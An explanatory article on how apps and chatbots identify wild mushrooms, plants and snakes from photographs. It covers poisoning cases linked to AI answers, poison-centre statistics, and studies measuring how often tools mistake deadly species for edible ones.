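# Inconsistent answers in plant and mushroom identification, and when a model should abstain

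## Identifying wild plants and mushrooms from a photograph

Identification tools are apps and chatbots that name a species from a photograph. Walkers, gardeners and volunteer naturalists use them to learn what grows around them, and some people use them to decide what to eat. A wrong name does a naturalist very little harm, but a forager who trusts it can eat a poisonous species and suffer liver failure. The same tool can also give different answers to the same picture, so researchers have looked for ways to detect unreliable answers and have designed tools that withhold them.

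### Two questions in one

Someone who photographs a mushroom and asks "can I eat this?" is asking which species it is and whether people can safely eat that species. The photograph can help answer only the first question, because toxins are not visible in an image. Zhang and Hu (2026), in *极其不靠谱！用AI技术识别蘑菇是否有毒风险很高*, a report for the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, report specialists' explanation that the AI tool compares the photograph with labelled photographs of mushrooms, selects a species, and then looks up that species' toxicity in its records. In July 2026, a family of three in Guizhou fell ill after cooking and eating wild mushrooms that an AI tool had labelled "non-toxic".

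*Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models* (Ghosh, Zhang and Schmidt, 2026) gives the example of a model mistaking a destroying angel, a deadly white mushroom, for a white button mushroom. Everything the model then writes about button mushrooms may be true, but it won't protect someone who eats the destroying angel.

The second step is mostly looking things up. *FungiTastic* (Picek, Janoušková et al., 2024), a dataset of some 350,000 records of Danish fungi, gives nearly every record a yes-or-no toxicity label and counts inedible species as poisonous as a precaution. With a table like that, the toxicity verdict is as reliable as the species identification. A fluent and accurate paragraph about edibility is therefore no evidence that the tool named the right species.

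### The death cap and the straw mushroom

The death cap, *Amanita phalloides*, kills more people than any other mushroom. It came from Europe and now grows near oaks and other trees in North America and Australia. The paddy straw mushroom, *Volvariella volvacea*, is a common food across much of Asia. According to *Deathcap Mushroom*, an Australian guide from CPBR, both species have a cup-like sac, the volva, around the base of the stem, and gills that stop just short of the stem. Three Laotians in Canberra ate death caps that they mistook for straw mushrooms, and people in New Zealand and the United States have made the same mistake. A woman in British Columbia also made it in 2008 and recovered after a long hospital stay, according to the Beaty Biodiversity Museum's *Amanita phalloides*.

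People made these identifications by matching what they found to a species they knew well from somewhere else, which is roughly what an identification tool does. Grown specimens of the two mushrooms differ, but while both are still closed "buttons", the match may be impossible to rule out by eye. Lucidcentral's *Paddy straw mushroom*, a fact sheet for growers, warns that nobody can distinguish the two at that stage.

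| Feature | Death cap | Paddy straw mushroom | In an ordinary photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base of the stem | White volva around a bulb | Volva too | Often out of sight in soil or grass |
| Ring on the stem | White, skirt-like | None | Visible from the side, if it has not rubbed off |
| Gills | White | Pale pinkish-brown | Out of sight from above |
| Spore print | White | Pink | Missing |
| What it grows on | Soil near oaks and other broadleaved trees | Sometimes compost heaps | Some ground, seldom the tree |

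An expert with the specimen in hand digs out the whole base, turns the cap over, and may slice a young mushroom in half to look for the outline of gills. The expert can also make a spore print by leaving the cap face down on paper for some hours while coloured dust falls from the gills. Smell helps too. Death caps start mild and turn pungent with age, while Duffy, in *CA Mushrooms*, describes a distinctive earthy odour in *Volvariella speciosa*, a wild relative of the straw mushroom. The season also helps a little, since death caps come up in autumn in Canberra, and the deadly *Amanita* species in California peak from October to April, although rain can extend the season.

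A photograph taken from above shows mainly the cap, whose colour is poor evidence because death caps range from yellowish green through olive to light brown. The volva, at the base of the stem, is the feature most likely to identify an *Amanita*, but the stem often breaks and leaves it in the ground. Weather and handling remove other clues. CPBR shows a photograph of a death cap beside a *Volvariella speciosa* from the same small Canberra park, both damaged by heavy rain, and asks the reader to pick the deadly one. A photograph also can't record smell, and it can show a spore print only if somebody has made one.

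Better photographs help. *Amanita Species Mushroom Poisonings* (Brandecker, Hayman and colleagues, 2026) reports that state officials and local mycologists identified the western destroying angel, *Amanita ocreata*, from patients' own pictures during the Californian outbreak of 2025–26. If someone has eaten a suspect mushroom and kept none of it, the California Department of Public Health recommends pictures that show the cap, stem and underside (*Poisonous Wild Mushrooms*). For plants, *What plant is that?*, a test of apps on British species, recommends combining images of different organs of the same plant, but still advises independent confirmation of any name an app suggests.

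Knowing where and when a fungus was found can help a model identify it from a photograph. When Picek and colleagues gave a FungiTastic model the habitat along with the picture, its first guess was right 2.3 percentage points more often. The material on which the fungus grew added 1.2 points and the month 0.9, and all three together added 3.6. The gains are modest, perhaps because the background of a photograph already shows some of the habitat.

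### What a death cap does, and when

Death caps reportedly taste excellent, and cooking or drying doesn't destroy their poisons. The important ones, amatoxins, pass from the gut into the liver, where they kill cells by blocking RNA polymerase II, an enzyme cells need to make proteins.

Someone who eats *Amanita phalloides* feels nothing at first, because its toxins do not irritate the gut. This silent phase lasts about ten hours on average, with a range of 6 to 40, according to *Acute Liver Failure Caused by Amanita phalloides Poisoning*. Vomiting, cramps and watery diarrhoea follow for a day or sometimes two, and doctors can mistake them for a stomach bug. Brandecker and colleagues describe a 29-year-old man who had eaten 20 foraged mushrooms. An emergency department diagnosed gastroenteritis and sent him home. He came back the next day and died four days later.

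After the vomiting, the patient's symptoms fade while blood tests show liver enzymes rising fast, a stage that Dimitrova, Cherneva and colleagues call "apparent convalescence" in *Amatoxin Intoxication and Wild Mushroom Poisoning* (2026). In severe cases the liver then fails, and the kidneys may fail with it. The California Department of Public Health's *Severe, Potentially Fatal Liver Damage in Children and Adults* (2025) places this 48 to 96 hours after the meal, though other accounts give a timetable some days longer. Some patients survive only with a liver transplant, and 10% to 20% die even with treatment.

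The delay before symptoms matters most for anyone who relies on an app. Many other poisonous mushrooms cause stomach trouble within an hour or two, while the forager still remembers the meal and perhaps has leftovers, though Dimitrova and colleagues point to fast-acting species that are also life-threatening. With a death cap, the whole family may have gone to bed before anyone feels ill. By then the body has absorbed the toxin, so pumping out the stomach achieves little. Silibinin, the drug that the Californian department prefers, seems to work best within 24 hours of the meal, and the delay plus a night of apparent food poisoning can use up most of that time.

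People also think less about the mushrooms they ate the longer symptoms take to appear, according to *Amanitins*, a review of these toxins. The first two patients in the Californian outbreak reached hospital four days after their symptoms began, though both recovered. Eating a small piece and waiting an hour is therefore not a valid test, and an evening without symptoms does not show that the tool was right. In its *Outbreak of Severe Illness and Deaths* (2026), the Californian department tells people who have eaten a poisonous mushroom to seek help at once, without waiting to feel ill. It also tells foragers to rely on local experts rather than apps, and says that even experienced foragers have struggled to tell these species from edible ones.

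### How a classifier ranks species

Many identification apps use a classifier, an image model that scores each species on a fixed list. Developers train the model on photographs labeled by species, adjusting it until the correct species tends to score highest. For a new photograph, the model computes one number per species, and a final step called the softmax converts those numbers into scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. The species are then ranked by score.

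Picek, Šulc and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Fungi Recognition*, describe FungiVision, a mushroom identification system they built for a Danish volunteer project. The phone sends the picture to a server, which returns a score for each species, and the app shows the ten most likely species for the user to compare with reference photographs. The developers hid the scores because they feared a high one would persuade somebody to eat a toxic mushroom. If no species reaches 0.5, the app warns that the prediction is uncertain.

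Because the scores must add up to 1, a photograph of a species missing from the list still gets a full set of scores, all for other species. This limitation matters for fungi because the dataset that Picek and colleagues assembled to train FungiVision's successor covers 1,604 species, while the project's volunteers have recorded about 8,300. Rare or poorly recorded species account for roughly a fifth of confirmed observations, according to *Improving Fungi Prototype Representations for Few-Shot Classification* (2025).

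Habitat can enter after the image scores, by a rule that Picek and colleagues use:

p(species | image, habitat) ∝ p(species | image) × p(species | habitat) / p(species)

The last two terms compare how common a species is in this habitat with how common it is overall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the image alone gives the straw mushroom 0.6 and the death cap 0.4, and that the user is standing under an oak. If straw mushrooms are a tenth as common under oaks as in the records overall, and death caps are five times as common, the products are 0.06 and 2.0. Rescaled to add up to 1, they become about 0.03 and 0.97, so the death cap now ranks first. The rule assumes that a species looks the same in every habitat, which its inventors admit is not always true.

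### How a chatbot writes its answer

A chatbot that accepts pictures is a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input but outputs only free text, as *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) explains for one such model. Ghosh and colleagues describe three parts: an image encoder that turns the picture into lists of numbers, a connector that converts those numbers into "visual tokens", and a language model that processes the tokens alongside words and writes the answer.

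The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. With v for the visual tokens and t₁ to tₙ for the words of the answer, the general formula in *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an introduction to these models, becomes

p(t₁, …, tₙ | v) = ∏ p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁, v)

where the user's question belongs to the earlier text too. The procedure involves no fixed list of species and no score for each. The species name is just a few tokens in a sentence, and whatever follows depends on it: once "straw mushroom" is in the text, a recipe becomes a likely continuation. Naming, looking up and advising all happen in one stretch of prose, and the reader cannot easily see where one stops and the next begins.

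*Can Vision-Language Models Stay Helpful When Facing Implicit Risks?* (2026) includes an example in which a photograph of mushrooms accompanies a cheerful request for cooking methods. Three of the models compared replied that these were, or appeared to be, death caps, and two of them then suggested safe mushrooms or ways to cook them. The warnings erred on the side of caution, but the photograph is not enough to establish the species, so the models were guessing and could as easily have named an edible one.

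A language model can also lose detail that the encoder captured. Ghosh and colleagues tested 15 vision-language models on pictures of flowers, pets, food and general objects, with five possible names for each. Molmo chose correctly 68.4% of the time, while its image encoder alone was correct 86.7% of the time. The best model still trailed its encoder by 4.6 percentage points. These models were small and well behind the leading chatbots of late 2026, so the gap may differ in size for those chatbots. Still, the comparison shows that how well a model converses about images in general is a poor guide to how well it tells similar things apart.

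### Abstaining, coverage and the error that kills

A model abstains when it withholds an answer that is not reliable enough. In the usual design, which *Leveraging Data to Say No* (2026) describes for image models, the model computes an answer and a confidence score, and gives the answer only if the score reaches a threshold. The plant app Flora Incognita, for example, gives no name when its best score is below 0.2 and several names when the score is between 0.2 and 0.7, according to *Evaluating species identification apps as a tool for small plot-based surveys*.

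Coverage is the share of inputs that a model answers. A tool that receives 200 photographs and abstains on 50 has a coverage of 75%. Lower coverage can reduce the error rate among the remaining answers, as *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) notes, but it leaves more people without an answer.

A false-edible error is an answer that presents a poisonous specimen as an edible species or as safe to eat. Not every wrong name is a false-edible error. If a tool mistakes a death cap for a western destroying angel, which is also poisonous, the forager still throws the mushroom away. A chatbot can also name a death cap correctly but make a false-edible error by saying that thorough cooking makes it safe. Picek and colleagues contrast false-edible errors with the reverse, calling an edible mushroom poisonous, which at worst leaves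 the forager with no mushrooms. Ordinary accuracy counts both errors equally. A low false-edible rate can also mislead if it is reported without coverage, because a tool that abstained on every photograph would have a rate of zero.

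## What poison centres record about identification by app

A false-edible error causes harm when someone eats the mushroom, and a poison centre is often among the first to hear about it. Poison centres advise the public and clinicians on poisonings, mostly by telephone, and record each case. Health agencies and journalists rely on these records when they warn people against identification apps. The records give a fair idea of how many people swallow a suspect mushroom, but it is much harder to tell from them whether an app was involved.

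### American figures

American statistics count "exposures", meaning actual or suspected contact with a possible poison, whether or not the person falls ill. In *Mushroom poisoning epidemiology in the United States* (2018), Brandenburg and Ward found 133,700 mushroom exposures between 1999 and 2016, or 7,428 a year, in the National Poison Data System, which pools the records of the country's poison centres. About 39 exposures a year caused major harm, and 52 people died over the period, roughly three a year.

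*Mushrooming Risk* (Claypool, 2024), a report from the consumer group Public Citizen on AI mushroom tools, gives the same totals but dates them 1999 to 2019. The end year is wrong, because 133,700 cases at 7,428 a year cover 18 years, which is 1999 to 2016 inclusive.

Children under six accounted for 62% of these cases, and they would not have used an app to identify the mushroom first. The remaining exposures, about 2,800 a year, include people who took hallucinogenic mushrooms on purpose. Most of the deaths involved older adults who had mistakenly eaten mushrooms containing cyclopeptides, the group of toxins that includes amatoxins. Brandenburg and Ward think that misidentification is the most common cause of poisoning and that education might prevent some of it. If apps increase or reduce mushroom deaths, they probably do so among adults like these.

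More recent national figures are patchy. Centres took about 6,500 mushroom calls in 2022 and more than 7,250 in the first ten months of 2023, according to Wayne State University's *Mushrooms' popularity is booming, but so are poisonings, experts warn*. If calls and exposures are roughly equivalent, 2022 had slightly fewer exposures than the annual average between 1999 and 2016, when few foragers had an app that could name a mushroom. So the spread of apps has not produced an obvious jump in the national count, though it may have added cases that were offset by a fall in others.

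The centres' association publishes its annual reports about a year late to allow time for following up patients. The newest one on its *Annual Reports* page covers 2024, when the centres recorded 2,092,689 human exposures to all substances, according to America's Poison Centers (2026). The association highlights one mushroom trend, exposures to chocolates and gummies made with psychedelic mushrooms. It counted 1,195 of these between January 2023 and June 2025, more than two thirds of them intentional, and none involved a foraging app.

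The number of calls to poison centres also differs from the number of patients. *Health Care Utilization and Outcomes Associated with Accidental Poisonous Mushroom Ingestions* (Gold, Kiernan and colleagues, 2021) used emergency-department, hospital and insurance databases to estimate how many people needed treatment. Poison centres were receiving reports of about 7,500 poisonous mushroom ingestions a year at the time.

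Raymond-King, Aldy and colleagues (2025) state in *Toxic plant ingestions among patients with medical toxicology consultations, 2017–2024* that toxic plant ingestions are increasing in the United States. Plant exposures show the same skew towards small children. In Oregon in 2024, plants were the sixth most common exposure among children aged five and under, with 895 cases, behind such things as cleaning products and painkillers. They were not in the top six for any older age group (Oregon Poison Center, 2025). Adults who mistake a poisonous root for a wild vegetable are rare in these figures, which don't show how they chose the plant.

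### The Californian outbreak of 2025–26

Between 1 August and December 2025, the poison centre in Sacramento took 358 cases of people who had eaten mushrooms, 204 of whom needed a medical evaluation (UC Davis Health, 2025). These cases cover every kind of mushroom, so they don't measure the size of the amatoxin outbreak. One person had died by then. *California Warns Against Foraging as Toxic Mushrooms Kill Four*, a health-news item on the website of the clinic group OrthoAtlanta, reports that the toll later reached four and that mushroom exposures across the United States from September to January were 40% higher than a year earlier.

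Experts attributed the outbreak to early rain and a warm autumn, which produced large numbers of death caps across Northern California and the Central Coast. Many of the patients spoke Spanish, Mixteco or Mandarin, and Spanish was the main language of more than 60%. That would fit the older mistake of confusing a local mushroom with one known from another country, although a patient's language is weak evidence of how they identified the mushroom. The state health department advised against relying on apps as a precaution, which is not evidence that the patients had used one.

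### France, Australia and China

French reporting in the autumn of 2026 blamed AI more directly. *700 intoxications aux champignons depuis septembre* (Landais, 2026) reports that Anses, the national food safety agency, had counted 700 mushroom poisonings from the start of September to 21 October. *Cueillette de champignons* (Leduc, 2026) splits the count into nearly 500 cases in September and more than 200 in early October. According to Leduc, the poison centre in Bordeaux recorded 211 cases in Nouvelle-Aquitaine in October 2026, compared with 74 in October 2025.

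Leduc blames artificial intelligence in the headline and presents the near-tripling as a direct result of careless app use. Magali Labadie, who heads the Bordeaux centre, wants people to stop using the apps to check a harvest. Leduc also quotes Anses as advising people not to eat any mushroom identified with a smartphone app, because the risk of error is high. This advice may be sound, but Leduc does not say how many of the 211 patients had used an app.

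*Recent Advances in Toxic Wild Mushroom Distribution and Social Epidemiology* reports that France records about 1,300 mushroom poisonings in an ordinary year. The 700 recorded by late October, with the season in full swing, are a little over half of that, so the national total is also less surprising than it may seem. The rise in Nouvelle-Aquitaine is harder to dismiss and needs an explanation.

The Victorian Poisons Centre in Australia took more than 400 calls about mushrooms in 2025, nearly half of them about children under five, according to the South Gippsland Sentinel-Times' *Mushroom foragers warned against using AI apps for identification*. The centre had earlier reported poisonings in people whose app had misidentified a mushroom, making it one of the few centres to have linked apps to its own cases. Claypool recounts that Australian poison researchers tested three apps in 2022 after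 a rise in poisonings.

The Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention investigated 599 mushroom poisoning outbreaks in 2024, with 1,486 patients and 13 deaths, up from 505 outbreaks and 1,303 patients in 2023, when 16 people died (Food Safety News, *Almost 600 mushroom poisoning outbreaks recorded in China*, 2025). About 0.9% of the Chinese patients in 2024 died, compared with 0.04% of the American exposures between 1999 and 2016. These rates are barely comparable, because the Chinese investigators counted people in poisoning outbreaks, while the American total includes calls from parents worried about a nibbled mushroom.

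In the Chinese data, investigators identified 110 poisonous species in 2024, eight of which nobody had previously documented as poisonous. An identification tool could have named any of those eight correctly and still labelled it harmless if it relied on an older toxicity table.

### The Wuhan family

The fullest account of a poisoning after an AI answer comes from Wuhan. *野蘑菇有毒吗* (2026), a safety notice on the portal Sina (新浪网), dates the poisoning to the Dragon Boat holiday in June 2026. The newspaper Changjiang Daily (长江日报) reported it on 5 July in *被AI识别为“无毒”后，一家三口吃下剧毒蘑菇，9岁男孩生死抢救8天* (2026). A couple and their son, whom the paper calls Xiao Ao, picked wild mushrooms on a trip to the hills. The mushrooms looked like *jizong*, an edible kind that grows out of termite nests. To check, the family asked an AI tool, which answered "non-toxic", and they cooked the mushrooms.

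All three were soon vomiting. The mother gave the boy salt water to make him vomit more, and he felt better and went to bed. In the early hours of the morning the vomiting returned, and they went to hospital. By that afternoon Xiao Ao was in paediatric intensive care with the most severe grade of amatoxin poisoning. His liver was failing, the failure had begun to affect his brain, and fluid had collected in his chest and abdomen. He recovered and went home after eight days.

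Some differences between *jizong* and a deadly *Amanita* are easy to miss in a photograph. A specialist interviewed by Zhang and Hu for CCTV compares white *jizong* with *Amanita exitialis*, which has a ring on its stem. *Jizong* has no ring, and a long root-like extension runs from its stem down to the termite nest. In a photograph, soil may hide this extension, as it often hides an *Amanita*'s volva.

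Later reports differ on the child's age and sex. *一家三口AI识菇中毒4岁女童进ICU一家三口轻信AI识菇吃完全中毒* (2026), from the broadcaster Lizhi News (荔枝新闻), describes a four-year-old girl. *一家三口AI识菇中毒，4岁女童进PICU* (2026), from the People's Daily health service (人民日报健康客户端), mentions a four-year-old girl in its headline but a nine-year-old boy in its text.

| | Changjiang Daily, 5 July | Lizhi News, 27 July | People's Daily health service, 5 August |
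|---|---|---|---|
| Child | Boy of 9 | Girl of 4 | Girl of 4 in the headline, boy of 9 in the text |
| The tool's answer | "Non-toxic" | No warning that the mushrooms were toxic | No warning that the mushrooms were toxic |
| At the hospital | Admitted after the second bout of vomiting | Parents at first refused admission | Parents at first did not have the child admitted |
| Recovery | Home after eight days | Out of danger on the third day | Out of danger on the third day |

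The boy's case is better documented than the girl's. The People's Daily service names the hospital, Zhongnan Hospital of Wuhan University, and quotes its head of paediatrics, Deng Youping. Sina gives the same hospital and age. The girl may belong to a second Wuhan family poisoned within a few weeks of the first, or a reporter may have made an error that the later headline repeated. Lizhi News writes that the girl's liver enzymes rose overnight from 1.5 to 10 times the normal level. The People's Daily service gives the same values for the boy and adds that his enzymes peaked at more than 100 times normal. Somebody seems to have attached one set of medical notes to two children. The reports support counting one family, and perhaps two.

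The disagreement over the tool's answer matters more for judging the tool. If it answered "non-toxic", it clearly made a false-edible error. If it only failed to warn, it may have named an edible species, which is also a false-edible error, or it may have given a name without saying whether the species was edible. None of the three accounts names the tool, so readers can't tell whether it was a classifier or a chatbot, and nobody can test it again on the same photograph.

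### Which other cases involve an app?

The Guizhou family whom Zhang and Hu describe may be the same as the Wuhan family. The family size and the tool's answer are the same in both stories, and the dates are only weeks apart. Guizhou's provincial broadcaster republished the Changjiang Daily article on 5 July, and the text mentions no city. A journalist who found it there months later could easily have taken it for local news. Until someone publishes a hospital or a town for the Guizhou patients, it would be rash to count the two families separately.

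Other reports give less detail. An Oregon family was hospitalised in 2015 after using an identification app on their mushrooms, according to *Using AI To Spot Edible Mushrooms Could Kill You*, an article circulated by the Society of Environmental Journalists. Claypool writes more generally that AI misidentifications have put people in hospital. The OECD's incident monitor lists a user of the Chinese chatbot Doubao who suffered acute kidney failure after eating a mushroom despite the chatbot's explicit warnings (*AI Misidentification of Mushroom Leads to User Poisoning in China* (2026)).

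An investigator can blame an app for a poisoning only after establishing that the patient consulted it before eating, what it answered, and what the mushroom was. The Wuhan boy's case comes closest to meeting this standard. His family used the tool first, the earliest report gives its answer, and the doctors diagnosed amatoxin poisoning, which identifies the kind of mushroom but not the species. The public figures for the 211 patients in Nouvelle-Aquitaine include none of this information. Some of those patients probably used an app, given how common apps have become, but the number could be five or a hundred. These patients and the Californian ones are at most suspected cases of app-related poisoning.

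### What a record leaves out

In *Trends in Mushroom Exposures Reported to the Florida Poison Information Center Network*, Chen, Lipscomb and colleagues (2026) analysed all 2,995 mushroom ingestions that met their criteria between 2014 and 2024. Their data, which used the national coding system, covered the date of the call, the patient's age and sex, the reason for the exposure, the category of mushroom, the symptoms and the outcome, but not how the patient had identified the mushroom. Nurses may well have mentioned an app in some case notes, but the researchers used the coded data and did not review individual charts.

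Even if poison centres recorded every use of an app, they often couldn't tell whether it was wrong, because the mushroom often goes unidentified. In Florida, 76.7% of the cases were recorded as "unknown mushroom", including all three deaths. The centres encourage staff to ask for photographs, but Chen and colleagues could not extract data on which cases had them or what anyone concluded from them. None of the network's toxicologists is a mycologist. Suspected cyclopeptide poisonings, where the species matters most, are not much better documented. The American Academy of Clinical Toxicology's *Question of the Day* (2020) describes a review of 148 such cases in the national data from 2008 to 2018. A mycologist had identified the mushroom in only 25, and confirmed cyclopeptides in 20 of those.

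A field for app use on a poison centre's form would also record false alarms. Claypool once ate honey mushrooms that he had identified with books, websites and the app Seek. His stomach felt odd, he began reading about a deadly look-alike, and he became so dizzy that he called an ambulance. His identification was correct, and doctors attributed his symptoms to a panic attack. The form would still have listed him as an app user who ate wild mushrooms and needed emergency care.

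Other gaps hide real cases. Reporting to the Florida centres is voluntary. Chen and colleagues suspect that doctors report simple cases less often, and hospitals with their own toxicologists may call only about severe ones. Some poisons also act too slowly for anyone to connect the illness with the meal. The deadly webcap contains orellanine, which may cause no symptoms for a week or two, as Claypool notes. By then the toxin has left the body and the kidneys are failing. A patient who has forgotten the meal is unlikely to mention the app. There could therefore be many more app-related poisonings than the handful reported in the press.

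### Why more calls need not mean more app errors

The near-tripling in Nouvelle-Aquitaine is weaker evidence than it looks, because a single pair of years can't separate a change in how people identify mushrooms from the effect of good mushroom weather. Such weather gives careful and careless foragers alike more to pick. Mushroom calls to the Minnesota centre rose even more sharply, from 26 between April and July 2023 to 90 in the same months of 2024. The Associated Press (2024) linked the surge across the Midwest to a warm, wet summer and a bumper crop of wild mushrooms.

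Foraging has also become more popular in recent years, according to Claypool. If twice as many people forage and each runs the same risk as before, poisonings double even if apps play no part. Deliberate drug use also adds to the totals. In Florida, exposures to psychoactive mushrooms held steady until 2018 and then rose by about 34% a year, after adjustment for the centres' overall call volume. Intentional exposures rose from 12 in 2014 to 91 in 2024. Someone who saw only the total for all mushrooms might attribute part of that rise to foragers' mistakes.

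What the records lack above all is the number of people who use an app and come to no harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that a centre did ask its callers, and that 20 of 60 poisoned foragers had used an app. If a fifth of all foragers in the region use apps, the risk for app users relative to everyone else is

(20 / 0.2) ÷ (40 / 0.8) = 100 ÷ 50 = 2

so app users are poisoned twice as often. If half of all foragers use apps, the same 60 records give

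(20 / 0.5) ÷ (40 / 0.5) = 40 ÷ 80 = 0.5

and app users are poisoned half as often. The centre's data are identical in both cases. Only a survey of foragers could tell them apart, and a poison centre doesn't talk to foragers who feel fine.

Knowing the share of app users would still not show how apps affect the risk of poisoning. Beginners may use them more than experienced pickers do, and beginners would make more mistakes with any method. Apps might also encourage people to eat wild mushrooms they would otherwise have left alone. This could raise the number of poisonings even if app users did better than beginners with a field guide. Experienced pickers can also accept a bad answer. In two of the three Wuhan accounts, the parents had picked mushrooms for years and used the AI tool as an extra check.

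Averted poisonings do not appear in poison centres' exposure records. A forager who photographs a death cap, reads the right name and throws the mushroom away has no reason to call a centre. If she does call before eating it, the centre may file the call as a request for information, and Chen and colleagues excluded such requests from their study. American centres handled 285,736 information requests about all substances in 2024, which America's Poison Centers reports separately from exposures. If an app saved ten people for each one it misled, the exposure records would include only the person it misled. To measure how often the tools identify a deadly species correctly, researchers have to test them on photographs of mushrooms that have already been identified.

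## How often identification tools are wrong about deadly species

Most tests of identification tools measure overall accuracy, the share of photographs that a tool names correctly, and many report only that. Someone deciding what to eat needs the false-edible rate, the share of poisonous specimens that the tool presents as edible. A tool can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

### Twelve tools and a hundred photographs

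A 2026 study in the journal *npj Science of Food* tested 12 identification tools on more than 100 photographs of nearly 60 mushroom species, the South Gippsland Sentinel-Times reports. The best tool was wrong almost one time in seven and the worst more than nine times in ten, and one of the wrong answers was "apple".

Calling a mushroom an apple is fairly harmless, since no forager would believe it. The dangerous mistakes are plausible ones, and the newspaper's figures don't show how many of those there were. The best tool may only have confused edible species with each other, or it may have identified several death caps as field mushrooms.

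The study used about two photographs per species, too few to measure how well a tool recognises any particular mushroom. If the best tool got 14 of 100 photographs wrong overall, its true error rate could plausibly be between 9% and 22%. The top scorer among the 12 tools probably also had some luck.

### Chatbots on Danish mushrooms

In September 2026 the software firm Quesma published a test of vision-language models that does separate the two figures. Quesma chose 55 species from two lists, Poland's official list of mushrooms that may be sold and Wikipedia's list of deadly species. The test used 1,040 photographs, 20 for most species, from FungiTastic, a dataset of Danish fungi whose species names experts have verified, some by DNA sequencing. Each model had to give the Latin names of the five most likely species, ranked from most to least likely.

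Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash was the most accurate, identifying 64% of the photographs correctly on its first guess, followed by Gemini 3.7 Flash with 61%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 53% and DeepSeek's V4 Flash Vision scored 30%. The two Gemini models are cheap to run but were more accurate than both Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so price was a poor predictor of accuracy on mushrooms.

Even the Gemini models misidentified about 12% of the poisonous mushrooms as edible species. Qwen3.8 27B did so for more than a third. Muse Spark 1.2 had a low rate of this error, which Quesma attributes to how often it declined to guess.

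Quesma also gives figures for individual species, including these five deadly ones:

| Species in the photograph | Named correctly | Named as an edible species | Named as an inedible species | Named as another poisonous species | An edible species it was taken for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death cap | 46% | 17% | 11% | 15% | Grisette |
| Funeral bell | 39% | 23% | 13% | 10% | Sheathed woodtuft |
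| Fool's funnel | 30% | 49% | 4% | 10% | The miller |
| Splendid webcap | 16% | 27% | 15% | 26% | Chanterelle |
| Fatal dapperling | 5% | 32% | 14% | 35% | White dapperling |

Between 7% and 16% of the answers in each row are unexplained, and some of these may be refusals. The percentages appear to pool the first guesses of all the models, although Quesma does not state how it combined them. If so, someone using Gemini probably runs a risk below 17% with a death cap, and someone using Qwen a risk above it. However many models are pooled, each row still rests on about 20 pictures, and a few bad ones could shift every model's answers in the same direction.

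The models recognised fool's funnel six times as often as the fatal dapperling, but they also mistook it for an edible species more often, because it resembles the miller and the field mushroom, which people eat. Models that missed the fatal dapperling often chose the stinking dapperling or the shield dapperling, which are also poisonous. The models identified the edible hornbeam bolete correctly only 9% of the time, but 73% of their answers were other edible species, which are mostly harmless mistakes for a cook.

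Foragers have long confused the funeral bell with the sheathed woodtuft. heise online's *Pilze sammeln mit KI* (2026) warns that apps and chatbots asked to tell the two apart sometimes give deadly advice.

Quesma's figures only approximate what happens when someone asks a chatbot whether a mushroom is safe to eat. The models had to output bare names, so they couldn't add a warning, or name a death cap correctly and then declare it safe. The photographs are public, so some may have been in the models' training data, which would make the results look better than they should. Some of the edibility labels are also debatable. The yellow knight, for example, is on both the Polish list of mushrooms that may be sold and the list of deadly species, and Quesma counts it as deadly.

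### Earlier tests of mushroom and plant apps

Australian researchers had already tested apps on photographs from suspected poisonings. *A comparison of the accuracy of mushroom identification applications using digital photographs* (2023) covers 78 specimens whose photographs were sent to the Victorian poison centre or the Royal Botanic Gardens Victoria in 2020 and 2021. A mycologist confirmed the species, and three researchers separately ran the photographs through three apps.

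| App | All specimens named correctly | Poisonous specimens named correctly | Death caps named correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture Mushroom | 49% | 44% | 60% |
| Mushroom Identificator | 35% | 30% | 67% |
| iNaturalist | 35% | 40% | 27% |

Picture Mushroom was the most accurate app overall, but Mushroom Identificator recognised slightly more of the death caps. The smallest number of death-cap identifications that fits all three percentages is 15, and with 15 the two apps differ by only one identification, which could be chance. iNaturalist's poor result is harder to attribute to chance.

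The 95% confidence interval for Picture Mushroom's 49% runs from 0 to 100%, which is far wider than 78 specimens alone would produce. This is probably because the researchers calculated it from the three testers' separate results, which differed a lot even though they all used the same photographs.

The study also mentions three false identifications of death caps, two by Picture Mushroom and one by iNaturalist. It is unclear whether the apps gave death caps another species' name or called other mushrooms death caps. If they gave death caps another name, most of iNaturalist's misses must have been vague answers or no answer, which are much less dangerous than confidently calling a death cap a field mushroom. The percentages in the table count all of these as failures.

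Plant apps did somewhat better in early tests. Around 2020, two toxicologists tried three of them on 17 common toxic plants, photographing the leaves, the flowers and the whole plant for at least ten specimens of each species. PictureThis identified 10 of the species correctly every time, Pl@ntNet 8 and PlantSnap 1. One wrong name in 30 photographs was enough to fail a species. The difference between 10 and 8 species is too small to show that PictureThis is better than Pl@ntNet, and the scores count mistaking a toxic plant for a wild vegetable the same as mistaking it for another toxic plant.

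An app's rank depends on how testers score it. In *A repeatable scoring system for assessing Smartphone applications ability to identify herbaceous* (2023), Campbell, Peacock and Bacon tested six apps on 280 photographs of flowers and 280 of leaves from 38 species in Ireland. Pl@ntNet's first suggestion was the right species for 88% of the flowers. iNaturalist's was right for less than 4%, the lowest of the six, because it often put a genus first rather than a species. When the researchers gave partial credit for a correct genus or family, iNaturalist's average for flowers rose to 6.45 points out of 8, slightly ahead of PlantSnap and Seek.

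A genus can be a more useful answer for a forager than a species. If a photograph of a death cap doesn't show enough detail to identify the species, "some kind of *Amanita*" is still correct, and it is enough to put a sensible beginner off eating the mushroom. A test that accepts only species names scores that answer no higher than "field mushroom", an edible species.

### Snakes

Snake identification has the same problem, but the user may already have been bitten. In *Digital Health Apps and Web-Based Platforms to Support the Prevention and Management*, Hosemann, Gries and colleagues (2026) tested three apps on 24 verified photographs, two for each of 12 medically important venomous species. They had first excluded apps with poor reviews or unrealistic claims, including one whose developer advertised an accuracy of more than 100%.

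The app Snake ID identified only 2 of the 24 snakes correctly. It identified 10 as non-venomous species and detected no snake in 5 photographs. Frog Identifier Reptile ID did much better, identifying 13 correctly and only 1 as a non-venomous species. It gave the wrong venomous species for 9, which should still keep a walker away from the snake but could mislead a doctor choosing an antivenom. The third app, AI.Nature, returned no result for any photograph.

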